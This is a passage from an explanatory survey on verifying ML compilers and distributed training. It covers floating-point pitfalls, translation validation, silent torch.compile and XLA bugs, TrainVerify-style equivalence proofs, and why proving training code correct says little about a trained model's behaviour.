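These proofs cover each rule as someone rewrote it in TensorRight's language, not the XLA code that applies it. Cano and colleagues describe the kind of bug that such proofs can miss. XLA replaces the running total of a repeated constant c with c, 2c, 3c and so on. That rule is correct, but the code ignored conversions between number types along the way. A program that cut 1.75 down to the integer 1 before adding should have returned 1, 2, 3, 4, but it returned 1.75, 3.5, 5.25, 7.

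### Rules that fail on rounded numbers

TensorRight's proofs use real numbers, for which the order of addition doesn't affect the result. In floating-point arithmetic it can. For example, (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) + 1 gives 1, but 10²⁰ + (−10²⁰ + 1) gives 0, because rounding removes the 1. Compilers routinely reorder sums, because a chip can add many numbers in parallel only if it groups them. Most of the resulting differences are tiny, but a proof over the real numbers doesn't show whether a reordering causes a tiny difference or an error like the one above.

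Extra precision can cause errors too. Some training code computes the rounding error of a number x by converting it from 32 bits to 16 bits and back, then subtracting the result from x. For x = 0.1, the error is about 0.000024. By default, XLA keeps intermediate values in 32 bits, so inside one fused group it skipped both conversions and computed x − x = 0. All 131,072 results were 0, but at least 93.7% should have been nonzero. In real arithmetic the conversions do nothing, so a proof over the real numbers would have shown the change to be correct.

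The bug disappeared when engineers split the fused group to inspect it, because the chip then wrote the intermediate values to memory in 16 bits. Cano and colleagues found the bug by pausing the chip partway through the intact group and reading its registers.

A solver can model rounding exactly. *LifeJacket* (2016) does this for LLVM, a compiler framework that Clang and many other compilers use. It translates the code before and after a floating-point optimisation into formulas and uses the SMT solver Z3 to check whether they agree. The developer can attach conditions, for example that x is a normal number, not infinity or NaN. This works for short sequences of instructions, but Arora and colleagues report that solvers can't reason efficiently about floating-point precision in tensor rules.

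Exact agreement may also be the wrong standard, since it would forbid nearly all reordering of sums. The usual alternative is to accept any difference below a chosen tolerance. Someone then has to decide how much error is acceptable in a network, and the compiler has no information about how the numbers will be used.

### Checking one compilation at a time

Translation validation applies equivalence checking to the compiler's input and output. If a solver shows that the two always agree, that compilation is correct, even if the compiler has bugs that would affect other programs.

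*LLVM Translation Validation Automated with Large Language Models and Lean* (2026) describes Alive2, the leading validator for LLVM. Alive2 is bounded, so its guarantee covers only a limited number of iterations of each loop. It can run out of time on wide numbers, long instruction sequences and complicated formulas. The paper's own tool, Trivet, instead uses a language model to write a proof in Lean. Lean checks the proof, so a mistake by the model can't cause a wrong optimisation to be accepted, provided the theorem states the right claim.

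Machine-learning compilers often build on MLIR, a framework within the LLVM project. *Towards a high-performance AI compiler with upstream MLIR* (2024) explains that MLIR lets developers define dialects, sets of operations and types for one purpose. The Linalg dialect, for example, describes linear algebra on whole tensors or on blocks of memory. A compiler translates a program step by step from a dialect like this into dialects closer to the hardware. To validate a step with an SMT solver, a tool needs a logical formula for every operation in the source and target dialects.

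Take the digit reader's first multiplication, with a batch X and weights W. Linalg can express it as one operation, whose result at row i and column j is

X[i, 1] · W[1, j] + X[i, 2] · W[2, j] + … + X[i, 784] · W[784, j]

The generated code might add the products in 49 blocks of 16 and then add up the 49 subtotals. To compare the two without multiplying anything, the solver can treat each product as an unknown value and check that every product on one side matches exactly one on the other. TensorRight handles sums in a similar way. The check would catch a loop that skipped the last block, but it assumes that the order of addition doesn't matter, so it would miss rounding errors.

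Translation validation suits networks in that a company may compile a model once and run it millions of times, so a slow check is acceptable. If the check fails, the company can run the unoptimised version. But a solver that times out on a long sequence of instructions won't be able to check a graph of 10,000 operations in one piece. Tools that compare a distributed plan with the original model face the same problem of scale.

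### Silent bugs in PyTorch's compiler

Most assurance for the compilers in daily use comes from testing. *Demystifying the Silence of Correctness Bugs in PyTorch Compiler* reports 116 silent bugs with confirmed causes that testing had missed in torch.compile. The bugs come from two years of PyTorch bug reports, up to April 2025.

| Where the fault lies | Bugs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Translating operations into low-level code | 44 | A function that places values on a matrix's diagonal put a new axis in the wrong position when the user gave a negative axis number |
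| Managing memory | 39 | The program replaced some values with their absolute values, but a second tensor sharing the same memory kept the old ones |
| Capturing or reusing the graph | 23 | A model that should return 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7 in successive calls returned 2, 3, 4, 5, 5, 5 |
| Other | 10 | A compiler setting that permits unsafe arithmetic shortcuts changed the rounding |

The model in the third row counts its own calls and uses the count to look up an answer. The compiler saves a graph along with the conditions under which reusing it is safe. Those conditions didn't include the counter, so from the fifth call on, the compiler reused an outdated graph.

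In the year to April 2025, PyTorch's developers marked 296 issues as high priority, and 57 of them (19.2%) were silent errors of this kind. Compiler crashes made up 19.57%. In one of the silent cases, training of the language model OLMo failed to converge. By the study's count, 253 of 1,582 reported bugs in torch.compile (16%) involved wrong outputs, compared with 41% of the high-priority ones. Developers seem to treat silent errors as more serious than other bugs, so the 19.2% figure reflects their concern as well as how often the errors occur.

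The team then tested five fuzzers, which generate large numbers of test programs, on 77 of the 116 bugs that they could reproduce and match to a repair. Together the fuzzers found 26 (33.8%), and no single tool found more than 12. They caught 17 of the 33 bugs in translating operations, 6 of the 22 memory bugs and none of the 15 graph bugs. Fuzzers for compilers usually compile a model, run it once and compare the result with the uncompiled version, so they can't detect an error that first appears on the fifth call. Testing every operation isn't enough either, because at least one fuzzer had tried the operation behind each of 13 missed bugs, but not with the unusual values that trigger the fault.

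To show that knowledge of past bugs helps, the team built AlignGuard. It uses a language model to identify what triggered an old bug from the bug's report and fix, then works that pattern into PyTorch's existing tests. AlignGuard found 23 new bugs. PyTorch's developers confirmed all of them, marked 14 as high priority and had fixed 10 when the study appeared. Twelve were memory bugs, a type the five fuzzers had mostly missed. The old bugs given to AlignGuard were of the same kinds as the ones it found, so this doesn't show how well it would find new kinds.

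### Fuzzing XLA at Google

XLA has nearly 200,000 test cases, and running them all on every supported kind of hardware takes over a million runs. Silent bugs still get through, because there are far more possible combinations of operations, block sizes and settings than any fixed set of tests can cover.

Google had a tool that compiles heavily used operations from real workloads in many ways each day to find the fastest. Its engineers extended it to also compare the outputs. All versions should compute the same result, so a difference beyond the tolerance suggests a bug. In one case, the tool flagged an error that was still unfixed a few days later, when a customer reported that its evaluation scores had fallen by a factor of 100. To save a few bytes, the compiler had left out a record of which totals it had already started, so later parts of a sum overwrote earlier ones instead of adding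 to them.

The engineers also use language models as agents, which read the compiler's source code, write programs to break it and propose fixes for people to approve. One agent found that writing a value to position 5 of a list of 300 numbers also overwrote position 261. The compiler had numbered the positions with 8-bit integers, which repeat after 256 values, so positions 5 and 261 got the same number.

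Fuzzers also raise false alarms. For instance, a random negative input to a square root produces a NaN, which does not equal any value, including itself. Cano and colleagues write that even a 5% false-alarm rate is fatal because engineers soon ignore the reports. Their tool therefore uses interval arithmetic to work backward through the graph and find input ranges that are safe for every operation.

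The project has led to fixes for more than 142 bugs, and another 103 are under review. Of the fixed bugs, 43% were in the lowest layer, which generates code for the chip's registers and memory, 25% were in the high-level simplifiers and rewrites, 14% were in the handling of number formats, and 18% were in code for special processors and hand-written kernels. Proving the rewrite rules correct could therefore have prevented at most a quarter of these bugs, and fewer in practice, because some were in the code around a correct rule. The shares may depend on where the engineers and their agents looked.

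### A compiler bug in Claude's answers

In August and September 2025, users complained that the language model Claude was giving worse answers. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) traced the complaints to three faults. The first sent some requests to the wrong servers. The second was a wrong setting that made unlikely tokens such as Thai characters in English text probable. The third was a bug in XLA's compiler for TPUs that had gone unnoticed until a change in Claude's code exposed it.

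To choose the next token, Claude computes a probability for every candidate and picks at random among the likely ones. Finding the most probable candidates, an operation called top-k, is slow when the probabilities are spread over many chips, so Anthropic used an approximate version that may miss candidates near the bottom of the top k.

In December 2024, engineers noticed that the most probable token sometimes disappeared from the selection. The code computed probabilities in bf16, the 16-bit format with about two significant digits, but XLA ran some steps in 32 bits under the same default policy that skipped the conversions in Google's example. Suppose two tokens have probabilities of 0.4000 and 0.4005. In bf16 both round to the same number, while in 32 bits the second is larger. Steps that use different precisions can then rank the tokens differently, and the selection can omit the more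 probable one. The engineers added a workaround.

In late August 2025 Anthropic fixed the precision problem properly and removed the workaround, which had also been hiding a bug in approximate top-k. This bug sometimes produced completely wrong results for certain batch sizes and models. Whether it appeared depended on which operations ran before or after it and whether debugging tools were on. Anthropic confirmed that it affected Claude Haiku 3.5 and believes it may have affected some requests to Sonnet 4 and Opus 3. The company withdrew the change for Haiku on September 4 and for Opus 3 on September 12, then switched to exact top-k.

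The repair changed only the code that selects tokens, so Claude's weights did not cause the problem. Any proof about the function the weights compute would have remained valid while users received bad answers. Anthropic's benchmarks also did not reveal the problem, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake.

Approximate top-k is hard to verify by comparing its output with a single correct answer, because its definition allows several. Here, it would have been enough to verify that the most probable token is always on the list. The program that reproduced the bug on a TPU gave correct results on an ordinary processor, so a test comparing the two could have exposed the bug if it had used one of the affected batch sizes.

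## Can distributed training be proved to match the model as written?

Researchers can now prove that a plan for training across thousands of graphics cards computes the same result as the single-device model, even for models with hundreds of billions of weights. These proofs assume exact arithmetic and don't cover the software that carries out the plan.

### Splitting a model over many devices

Engineers split a large training run in three main ways and usually combine them:

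- Data parallelism gives every device a copy of the model and a share of the batch. The devices combine their gradients so that all copies make the same update.
- Tensor parallelism splits individual weight tables. The digit reader's first layer has 120 outputs, so each of two devices could hold the weights for 60 of them.
- Pipeline parallelism puts different layers on different devices and passes the data through them in micro-batches.

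The devices must then exchange numbers. An all-reduce adds up the partial results from a group of devices and gives each device the total.

Suppose a layer takes a number x and computes 3x on one device and 5x on another. If the loss rises by 1 for each unit of either output, its derivative with respect to x is 3 + 5 = 8. In the backward pass, one device holds the partial gradient 3 and the other holds 5. An all-reduce sums them, so both devices pass 8 back to the earlier layers. If the programmer leaves out the all-reduce, they pass back 3 and 5 instead. Both numbers have the right shape, so the program raises no error.

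The two copies of the model then drift apart. For example, if both devices store an earlier weight as 1 and its gradient equals the number passed back, a step size of 0.1 should move it to 0.2. Instead, it moves to 0.7 on one device and 0.5 on the other. Both moves are in the right direction, so the loss may well keep falling.

An all-reduce over the wrong group also raises no error. If two more devices are working on the other half of the batch and hold 1 and 2, an all-reduce over all four gives each device 11, when the first pair should get 8 and the second pair 3.

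Lu, Miao and colleagues (2025), in *TrainVerify*, looked for bugs caused by parallelization in the commits and issue reports of three training systems, Nvidia's Megatron-LM and Microsoft's DeepSpeed and nnScaler.

| Cause | Megatron-LM | DeepSpeed | nnScaler |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrongly split operation or tensor | 16 | 18 | 19 |
| Wrong order of work | 4 | 1 | 4 |
| Wrong or missing communication | 8 | 13 | 5 |
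| All bugs | 26 | 28 | 25 |

The columns add up to more than their totals because some bugs have several causes. One bug in Megatron-LM affected runs that split long texts across devices. The code multiplied the loss by the number of devices sharing a text, because a later step divided by that number. When a user chose to average the loss per token, the later step divided by the token count instead, but the code still multiplied the loss. With two devices, the gradients were twice as large as they should have been. Users and developers needed ten days to reproduce and diagnose the bug. In the year before the fix, people had filed more than five other reports about the same code.

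### How TrainVerify builds a proof

TrainVerify applies translation validation, the approach of checking one compilation at a time, to distributed training. It starts from the model as a programmer would write it for a single device of unlimited size. From this code it takes a graph of operations, the logical graph, which serves as the specification. nnScaler produces the execution plan, a second graph that records what each device computes and sends, and in what order. TrainVerify extends both graphs to cover a whole training step, including the backward pass, the weight update and measurements such as the length of the gradient. If f is the function that the logical graph computes and g the one that the plan computes, the claim to prove is

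for every x, g(x) = f(x)

As in the claim about compilers, the weights are just part of the input.

TrainVerify next replaces every number in both graphs with an unknown real number and every operation with its mathematical definition. To compare the two graphs, it also needs a record of which tensors correspond. nnScaler normally discards this record, called lineage, after splitting a model, so Lu and colleagues changed it to keep the record. For each tensor in the logical graph, the lineage specifies whether the devices hold slices to join, partial values to add up, or full copies.

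In the example above, let r₁ and r₂ be the partial gradients. The lineage requires each device to end up with a full copy of r₁ + r₂, which the all-reduce provides. Without it, the first device has only r₁, so the SMT solver Z3 searches for values where r₁ differs from r₁ + r₂. It immediately finds some, such as 3 and 5, and TrainVerify reports them as a counterexample.

No solver could handle billions of unknown weights, so TrainVerify shrinks the tensors first. This works because a network repeats the same calculation many times. Every entry of a matrix product comes from the same formula applied to different rows and columns, and moving to the next output entry shifts the input positions by a fixed step, so a few entries can stand for the rest. The length of a sum also makes little difference. If two order-independent ways of combining numbers agree on every pair, they agree on every longer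 list, because both combine the list two numbers at a time.

The shrunken tensors must still have compatible shapes, and the plan must still be able to split them. Any dimension that an operation sums over must keep at least two entries, so that there is still an addition to check. For two devices, the digit reader's first weight table could shrink from 784 by 120 to 2 by 2.

The theorem behind this step, as Lu and colleagues sketch it, is too strong. Under the theorem, two graphs that always agree on one output entry must agree on all of them. But a program that returns a square matrix and one that returns its transpose always agree on the top-left entry and can differ elsewhere. TrainVerify compares whole shrunken tensors, which would expose this difference if both axes keep two entries. But its algorithm also allows an axis to shrink to one entry. If both axes did, the comparison would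 miss the difference, because a 1-by-1 matrix equals its transpose.

Deep networks pose a separate problem, because the formula for a single output is too long for a solver. TrainVerify cuts both graphs into stages at the tensors that have lineage. For each stage, it assumes that the inputs correspond and proves that the outputs do. Each stage's conclusion is the next stage's assumption, so the whole plan is correct if every stage passes. Solvers can check many stages in parallel, because no proof has to wait for an earlier one to finish.

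### What the proofs cover

Lu and colleagues verified plans for two families of language models, Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, on one machine with 48 processor cores.

| Model | Weights | Devices in the plan | Time to verify |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | 8 billion | 512 | 0.5 hours |
| Llama 3 | 70 billion | 512 | 7.5 hours |
| Llama 3 | 405 billion | 8,192 | 47 hours |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 16 billion | 128 | 0.5 hours |
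| DeepSeek-V3 | 236 billion | 512 | 3.5 hours |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 671 billion | 2,048 | 31 hours |

Two days is short compared with a training run that lasts for weeks. But the largest DeepSeek plan differs from the one DeepSeek used, because nnScaler couldn't combine the types of parallelism the way DeepSeek did.

To test whether TrainVerify catches real bugs, the team recreated 14 from its survey in a plan for eight devices. TrainVerify found all 14, each within a minute. The team had chosen kinds of bugs the method covers, so this isn't a detection rate for all 79 in the survey. TrainVerify also found two kinds of previously unknown bug in nnScaler. In one, a plan split a text into pieces without splitting the table of word positions the same way, so the model treated each piece as the start of a text.

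The proof doesn't cover the kernels (the routines that do the arithmetic on a graphics card), the communication libraries, or how an optimizer manages its stored values. TrainVerify can't detect one type of bug in the survey, which updated only some of the stored gradients in the last step. The proof also assumes exact arithmetic, so it doesn't cover rounding differences that arise when 8,192 devices add numbers in a different order than one device would.

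Users can also set TrainVerify to accept an approximation. For example, engineers often restrict DeepSeek-V3's choice of subnetworks to a few machines to save communication. TrainVerify then checks a version of the plan without the restriction, so the proof covers a slightly different computation from the one that runs.

TrainVerify can't currently verify Megatron-LM itself, because Megatron-LM's parallel code is handwritten and doesn't produce the graph and lineage that the tool needs.

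### Rewriting graphs instead of solving formulas

An e-graph is a data structure that stores many equal expressions compactly. It groups equal expressions into classes, and each operation points to classes instead of individual expressions. If an e-graph contains two forms of a and three forms of b, it stores a + b once, and that entry represents all six sums.

Rewrite rules add new forms to the classes. Under one possible rule, a matrix product cut in two along the dimension it sums over equals the sum of the two smaller products. Applying this rule to the example's logical graph gives r₁ + r₂. A rule for all-reduce gives the same sum on the distributed side, so the two results join one class. Without the all-reduce, neither r₁ nor r₂ joins that class. The two graphs are equivalent if their final outputs end up in the same class.

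Zulkifli, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying Computational Graphs in Production-Grade Distributed Machine Learning Frameworks*, use this method in their tool Scalify. They object that TrainVerify is slow, needs lineage that many frameworks don't keep, and gives little help in finding the faulty line. Scalify records facts about whole tensors, such as "split along this axis over 32 devices", and reuses its results for layers with the same structure. It verified Llama 3.1 with 405 billion weights in 2 minutes and 37 seconds on a six-core processor.

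That figure isn't comparable with TrainVerify's 47 hours. Scalify checked a graph for running the model, with no backward pass or weight update, and split it over 32 processor cores instead of 8,192 graphics cards. It also doesn't yet support pipeline parallelism.

Scalify detected 17 of the 19 known bugs that its developers recreated, and five new ones in Amazon's frameworks. The two it missed arise outside the graph. A successful check is a proof only if the rewrite rules, about 6,500 lines of handwritten code, are correct. A failed check may mean only that a rule is missing. Zulkifli and colleagues claim that software bugs can't be the cause when a verified model performs badly. This goes too far, since they list scheduling bugs and errors before compilation among the faults that Scalify can't detect.

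*Verify Distributed Deep Learning Model Implementation Refinement with Iterative Relation Inference* (Wang, Ding and colleagues, 2025) presents Entangle, a tool developed at ByteDance and New York University that also relies on hand-written rules. Entangle checks whether the single-device model's outputs can be reconstructed from the distributed model's outputs. This suits models whose results stay split, for example if one device holds the digit reader's first five scores and another holds the last five. But the result of the check depends on which kinds of reconstruction are permitted. If addition is permitted, outputs of 3 and 5 can be used to reconstruct 8, even though neither device computes 8.

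### Comparing tensors within a tolerance

*TTrace* (Jiang, Fu and colleagues, 2025) runs the code instead of reasoning about it. It runs one training step of a small version of the model twice, once on a single device and once across several, with the same weights and data. It then reassembles the distributed tensors and compares them with the single-device ones, using the same relative difference as Plumbline's step check.

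Rounding normally causes some difference, especially in low-precision formats. To find out how much, TTrace runs the reference a second time with its inputs changed by about one rounding error. If this changes a layer's output by 1%, a distributed run that is also off by 1% there may be fine, but one that is off by 40% probably has a bug.

An error in one layer spreads to all later ones, so TTrace can also overwrite each layer's inputs with the same values in both runs, so that only the faulty layer differs. In one case, the code that looks up words in a table selected the wrong entries under tensor parallelism, and the loss curve took 4,000 steps, or more than six hours, to deviate by 3%. TTrace detected 11 known silent bugs in Megatron-LM and three new ones.

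Jiang and colleagues decided against using an SMT solver because it can't analyze custom graphics-card code and needs a lot of computation to check formulas with exponentials. TTrace runs the real kernels with real rounding, so it can catch faults that TrainVerify's proofs don't cover. However, it checks only the inputs and settings it is run on, and it misses faults smaller than its tolerance. Lu and colleagues point out that some bugs appear only at full scale, where no single device could run the reference.

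### Two implementations of one model

A model can also exist in two versions because different libraries implement it. Transformers and vLLM, for example, often use different operations and memory layouts for the same language model. *Verify Implementation Equivalence of Large Models* (Zhan, Xia and Hu, 2026) presents Emerge, which compares two such versions when they run a trained model. Emerge generates its rules because writing them by hand for every pair of libraries would be impractical.

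Emerge runs both versions on the same input and looks for tensors with nearly equal values. If two tensors match, Emerge proposes a rule that would explain why. For example, Transformers and vLLM both store one of GPT-2's weight tables, but one copy is the transpose of the other, and they use different functions to multiply by it. Emerge proposes that the two functions agree when one of the tables is transposed. If the rule passes a check, Emerge adds it to an e-graph and moves on to later operations.

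The strength of that check varies. Emerge uses Z3 to prove rules about simple arithmetic and rearranging tensors. It can only test rules on random inputs if they involve fused kernels or complicated operations, such as vLLM's attention routine. The GPT-2 rule is one of those tested. Across five models, Emerge used 86 rules, counting a rule once for each model that needed it. It proved 64 and only tested 22. Most attention rules were only tested, and all five models use attention, so their equivalence rests partly on testing. Zhan and colleagues saw no tested rule lead to a wrong result, but they acknowledge that one could.

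Emerge detected 10 of 13 known bugs. Of the three it missed, two were in branches the test inputs didn't reach and one was in weight loading. TTrace found seven of the 13, but it was built for distributed training, so the comparison gives Emerge an advantage. Emerge also found eight new issues, all of which developers confirmed. Three concerned a GPT-2 setting that scales the attention scores. Both Transformers and vLLM didn't apply it when the user chose certain fast attention routines.

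### The model as written

A comparison of vLLM with Transformers misses any fault that the two share, as do vLLM's own differential tests. The tools for distributed code have a similar weakness because they all treat the single-device version as correct. Lu and colleagues defend this choice by arguing that the single-device model is close to the mathematics and that people check it carefully. But TrainVerify also gets its logical graph from nnScaler, so if nnScaler mistranslated the model's code, the same error could appear in both graphs.

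Proofs of equivalence can catch some errors that look like faults in the model. In principle, they could catch the loss-averaging bug in Transformers if the logical graph computes the loss on the full batch and the plan splits that batch into micro-batches. But if a researcher's own code contains the broadcasting mistake that compares every prediction with every label, that mistake is part of the specification. A plan that reproduces it on 8,192 devices passes the proof, and a plan that computes the intended loss fails.

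## If the whole training pipeline were proved correct, what would we know about the weights?

Suppose researchers closed the gaps that remain in these proofs, from rounding to the kernels on the graphics card, and proved the training script correct as well. We would then know exactly how the weights came about, but usually very little about what the model does with new inputs. The argument has five steps:

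1. A correctness proof establishes that a program meets its specification, along with whatever follows from that specification.
2. The specification of a training program describes a procedure: start from the weights that this seed produces, and apply these updates to these data.
3. The proof therefore establishes that the weights θ are the output of that procedure.
4. A property such as "the model never classifies this region of inputs as safe" is a statement about the function f_θ, and the procedure doesn't mention it.
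5. The property therefore doesn't follow unless someone derives it from the procedure, the data and the seed.

Cryptographers have stated the third step formally. A zero-knowledge proof convinces someone that a claim is true without revealing the data behind it. *ZKBoost* (2026) defines such a proof for XGBoost, a method that builds models out of decision trees. The prover shows that it has a dataset D and a model M with M = TrainXGB(D). Any further property of M needs its own proof. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey, describes ZkAudit, a system in which the developer first proves that the weights resulted from training. Auditors can then request the value of any function of the weights and data, each with a new proof.

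Engineers can also build a desired property into the training procedure. The same survey describes Confidential-PROFITT, which proves that a decision tree was trained under fairness constraints. A pipeline could also run a sound checker on the finished weights and discard any that fail. Ordinary training scripts do neither. Selsam and colleagues claim only that a verified system has no errors "with respect to its specification". They note that bad results can also come from noisy data, a poor choice of model or an inadequate search strategy, among other causes.

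### A network trained on three examples

The toy network h(x) = a·relu(x) + b·relu(−x) is small enough to derive everything by hand. Suppose the training inputs are 1, 2 and 3, with labels 1, 2 and 3, and the loss is the mean squared error. On positive inputs h(x) = a·x, so

L(a, b) = (1/3) · [(a − 1)² + (2a − 2)² + (3a − 3)²] = (14/3) · (a − 1)²

∂L/∂a = (28/3) · (a − 1)

∂L/∂b = 0

With a step size of 0.05, each update on all three examples multiplies the distance between a and 1 by about 0.53. If a starts at 0, it reaches 0.998 after ten steps, and the loss tends to zero. The derivative for b is exactly 0 because b multiplies relu(−x), which is 0 on every example. This is also true for random batches, so b keeps the initial value set by the seed.

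For negative inputs, the network returns −b·x, so h(−2) = 2b. Suppose a device treats a reading x as safe when h(x) > 0, and its designers require that it never treat readings between −3 and −1 as safe.

| Initial b | Final training loss | h(2) | h(−2) | Does the device meet the requirement? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 2 | 1 | No |
| −0.3 | 0 | 2 | −0.6 | Yes |
| −1 | 0 | 2 | −2 | Yes |

The code is correct in every row. For positive inputs the seed makes no difference, even for inputs that had no example, such as 4, where h(4) = 4 in all three cases. For negative inputs, the requirement holds only if b happened to start at zero or below.

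Weight decay, a common setting that shrinks every weight slightly at each step, would remove most of this dependence. It adds λ·b to the gradient for b. With λ = 0.01, each step multiplies b by 0.9995, so h(−2) tends to 0 for every seed, and after 10,000 steps less than 1% of the initial b is left. This limit comes from the programmer's decision to use weight decay, since the three examples fit equally well with any b. The requirement can still fail, because in exact arithmetic a positive b never reaches 0, so h(−2) stays slightly positive and the device still treats −2 as safe.

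### The same code with random labels

A well-known experiment shows how little the training code determines about what a network of realistic size learns. In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) trained image classifiers twice, once on the true labels and once on random labels, with the same network, optimizer and optimizer settings.

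| Dataset and labels | Accuracy on training images | Accuracy on test images |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR10 (10 classes), true labels | 100% | 85.75% |
| CIFAR10, random labels | 100% | 9.78% |
| ImageNet (1,000 classes), true labels | 99.53% | 59.80% |
| ImageNet, random labels | 95.20% | 0.11% |

ImageNet has about 1.28 million training images, so the network memorized over a million meaningless labels. Training took only a small constant factor longer than on the true ones. Weight decay and dropout didn't prevent it either, since with both switched on, the ImageNet network still fitted 91.18% of the random labels. (A smaller network, AlexNet, did fail to fit random labels on CIFAR10 with weight decay.)

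A proof that the training code is correct holds for every dataset, so anything that follows from the proof alone must be true of the networks from both CIFAR10 runs. One network recognizes most new images and the other does no better than guessing, so the proof alone can't show that a trained network does better than chance on new images.

A network's predictions can also depend on the seed. In *Memorization in image classification*, Attri and Guth (2026) trained 20 networks from independent initial weights on CIFAR10 with the same random labels. The networks agreed almost perfectly on the training images. On new images, they became more confident and disagreed more as training went on. Across initial weights, the predicted label for a new image was spread evenly over the classes, so these predictions depend on the seed much as h(−2) does. With true labels, the 20 networks largely agreed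 on new images as well. Test images resemble training images, so this case is closer to h(4) in the toy network than to h(−2).

### The loss as the specification

The loss expresses the goal of training, so a proof could show that the final loss is low, but the training loss covers only finitely many examples. Zhang and colleagues prove that a two-layer network with 2n + d weights can produce any labels on n different inputs of d numbers each. So if we pick one new input and give it any label, a slightly larger network has weights that fit all the training data and also return that label.

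Their construction adds up terms of the form w·relu(x − t), with one threshold t just below each input. For the inputs 1, 2 and 3, thresholds of 0.5, 1.5 and 2.5 with weights of 2, −2 and 2 give sums of 1, 2 and 3, as required, and 5 at x = 4. A fourth term with threshold 3.5 is 0 at the three training inputs, so it can't affect the loss, but it adds half its weight at x = 4. With a weight of −2 the network returns 4 there, and with a weight of 190 it returns 100.

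*zkLLMPoT* (2026) presents a cryptographic proof of this kind of claim for language models. An auditor who accepts the proof knows that the developer's weights reach a stated loss on a public set of texts, and the developer can't swap in other weights. The proof doesn't tell the auditor anything about the weights' loss on other texts.

We could instead specify a low average loss on all future inputs, which is closer to what people want. Nobody can compute that average, because nobody knows the distribution of future inputs. Generalization bounds estimate it from the training data, but they assume that future inputs come from the same distribution as that data. Negative readings in the toy example break that assumption.

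### What optimisation theorems guarantee

For networks with ReLU and squared loss, Bolte and Pauwels's convergence theorem guarantees that if the weights stay bounded during training, they approach the set of critical points with probability one. At these points, backpropagation can return a gradient of zero.

In the toy network, the critical points are all pairs with a = 1 and any b. The theorem therefore guarantees that a tends to 1 but does not determine b.

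A critical point can also be a network that has learned nothing. For example, u·relu(v·x) with v = −1 outputs 0 on all of the same three examples, and its derivatives with respect to u and v are also 0. Training therefore never changes the weights, and the loss stays at 14/3. *Non-convergence of stochastic gradient descent in the training of deep neural networks* (2020) shows that training can fail to converge for relu networks if the number of random starts doesn't grow fast enough with the size of the network.

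*Complexity of Finding Stationary Points of Nonsmooth Nonconvex Functions* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2020) proves that no method using only function values and gradients can guarantee reaching even a point with a small gradient in finite time, for a broad class of functions that includes relu networks. For example, the slope of |x| is 1 or −1 everywhere except at its lowest point, so a method that stops very close to 0 still hasn't reached a small gradient. The paper proposes a weaker goal, a point where some average of the nearby gradients is small, and gives algorithms that reach it. The impossibility result concerns the worst functions in the class, so a particular network may be easier.

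*ProofLoom* (2026) notes that convergence theorems are checked mainly by peer review, and it uses language models to write machine-checked versions in Lean. Someone could then combine a convergence theorem with a proof about the code. The combined proof would be more trustworthy than the published one but would still guarantee only convergence.

### Reasoning about the whole run

The procedure, the data and the seed together determine the weights, so in principle everything about the weights follows from them. We could try to derive a property by tracking the weights through every update. *Certified Robustness to Data Poisoning in Gradient-Based Training* (2024) does something similar. It keeps a lower and an upper bound for each weight at every step, and proves that these bounds contain all weights that training could reach if an attacker altered a limited part of the data.

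If an attacker can change each of the toy network's labels by up to 0.1, the final a lies between about 0.957 and 1.043, and b keeps its starting value. If that value is −0.3, these bounds prove that the device meets its requirement despite the attack. The method can therefore prove the kind of property that correct code alone can't guarantee.

However, such bounds easily become too loose to be useful. Plain interval analysis ignores that the gradient in each update depends on a, so the range it computes for a widens at every step. In this example, it puts a between about −90 and 92 after 20 steps, although the true range is still within 0.05 of 1. A large training run updates billions of weights many thousands of times.

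Certifying a training run takes a lot of computation, even without deriving anything from it. According to *A Survey of Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Machine Learning* (2025), one early method is practical for relatively simple models such as logistic regression. A later system, zkDL, takes tens of seconds to prove the forward and backward passes of a network with 10 million weights.

Such an analysis also applies only to the data it started from, so anyone who changes the dataset has to repeat it. Adding the example (−1, 1) to the toy data drives b to 1, and the device fails its requirement, whereas adding (−1, −1) drives b to −1, and the device passes. For a large network, it is usually easier to run the training and examine the resulting weights, which is model verification.

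### Does training prefer some weights over others?

If so many weights fit the data, something other than the data must determine which ones training finds. For models that are linear in their weights, Zhang, Bengio and colleagues show that the starting point and the update rule do this. Each update adds a multiple of a training example to the weights, so weights that start at zero can only move in directions that the examples provide. Training then finds the smallest-length weights that fit the data perfectly.

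The toy network is linear in a and b, and each example changes only a during training. Starting from a = b = 0, training ends at a = 1 and b = 0, the smallest pair that fits the examples. The network then computes relu(x), which is correct everywhere if the labels came from relu(x) but wrong on every negative input if they came from the function x. The three examples are the same in both cases, so a theorem about which weights training selects doesn't establish whether those weights suit the problem.

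Small weights were also a poor guide to accuracy. On MNIST digits, a preprocessing step cut the test error from 1.2% to 0.6%, while the norm of the weights rose from about 220 to 390.

Later work has looked for better explanations. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) compared networks trained on true and on random labels and found that the inner layers had low rank with true labels and much higher rank with random labels. Low rank means that a few patterns account for most of each weight table. *What Do Neural Networks Learn When Trained With Random Labels?* (2020) reports that a network still picks up regularities in the images when trained on random labels, so training on them first can help it learn a later task, though under some conditions it hurts.

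Researchers disagree about how puzzling the random-label result is. *Understanding Deep Learning (Still) Requires Rethinking Generalization*, a 2021 update by Zhang's team, concluded that whatever makes networks generalize must differ from what makes them easy to train, and that a full mathematical account was still missing. Wilson's *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (2025) argues that no rethinking was needed. He shows that a high-degree polynomial with a penalty on its higher terms also fits pure noise and still does well on structured data. He also points to decades-old bounds that separate true labels from random ones because they depend on how compressible the learned function is, not on everything the network could have learned.

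Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026), in *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor*, accept that training seems to favor simple functions but know of no theorem showing that simpler individual functions generalize better. Whether a function counts as simple depends on the language used to describe it. In their view, the bounds Wilson relies on are tight only when functions that fit the data are also compressible, which is an assumption about the data.

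This objection challenges Wilson's explanation more than his bounds, which hold for any trained and compressed network. On either view, a guarantee about new inputs needs information that a proof of the training code doesn't contain. Wilson's bounds use the finished model's training error and compressed size, and Sterkenburg and colleagues would add an assumption about the problem the model was trained on.

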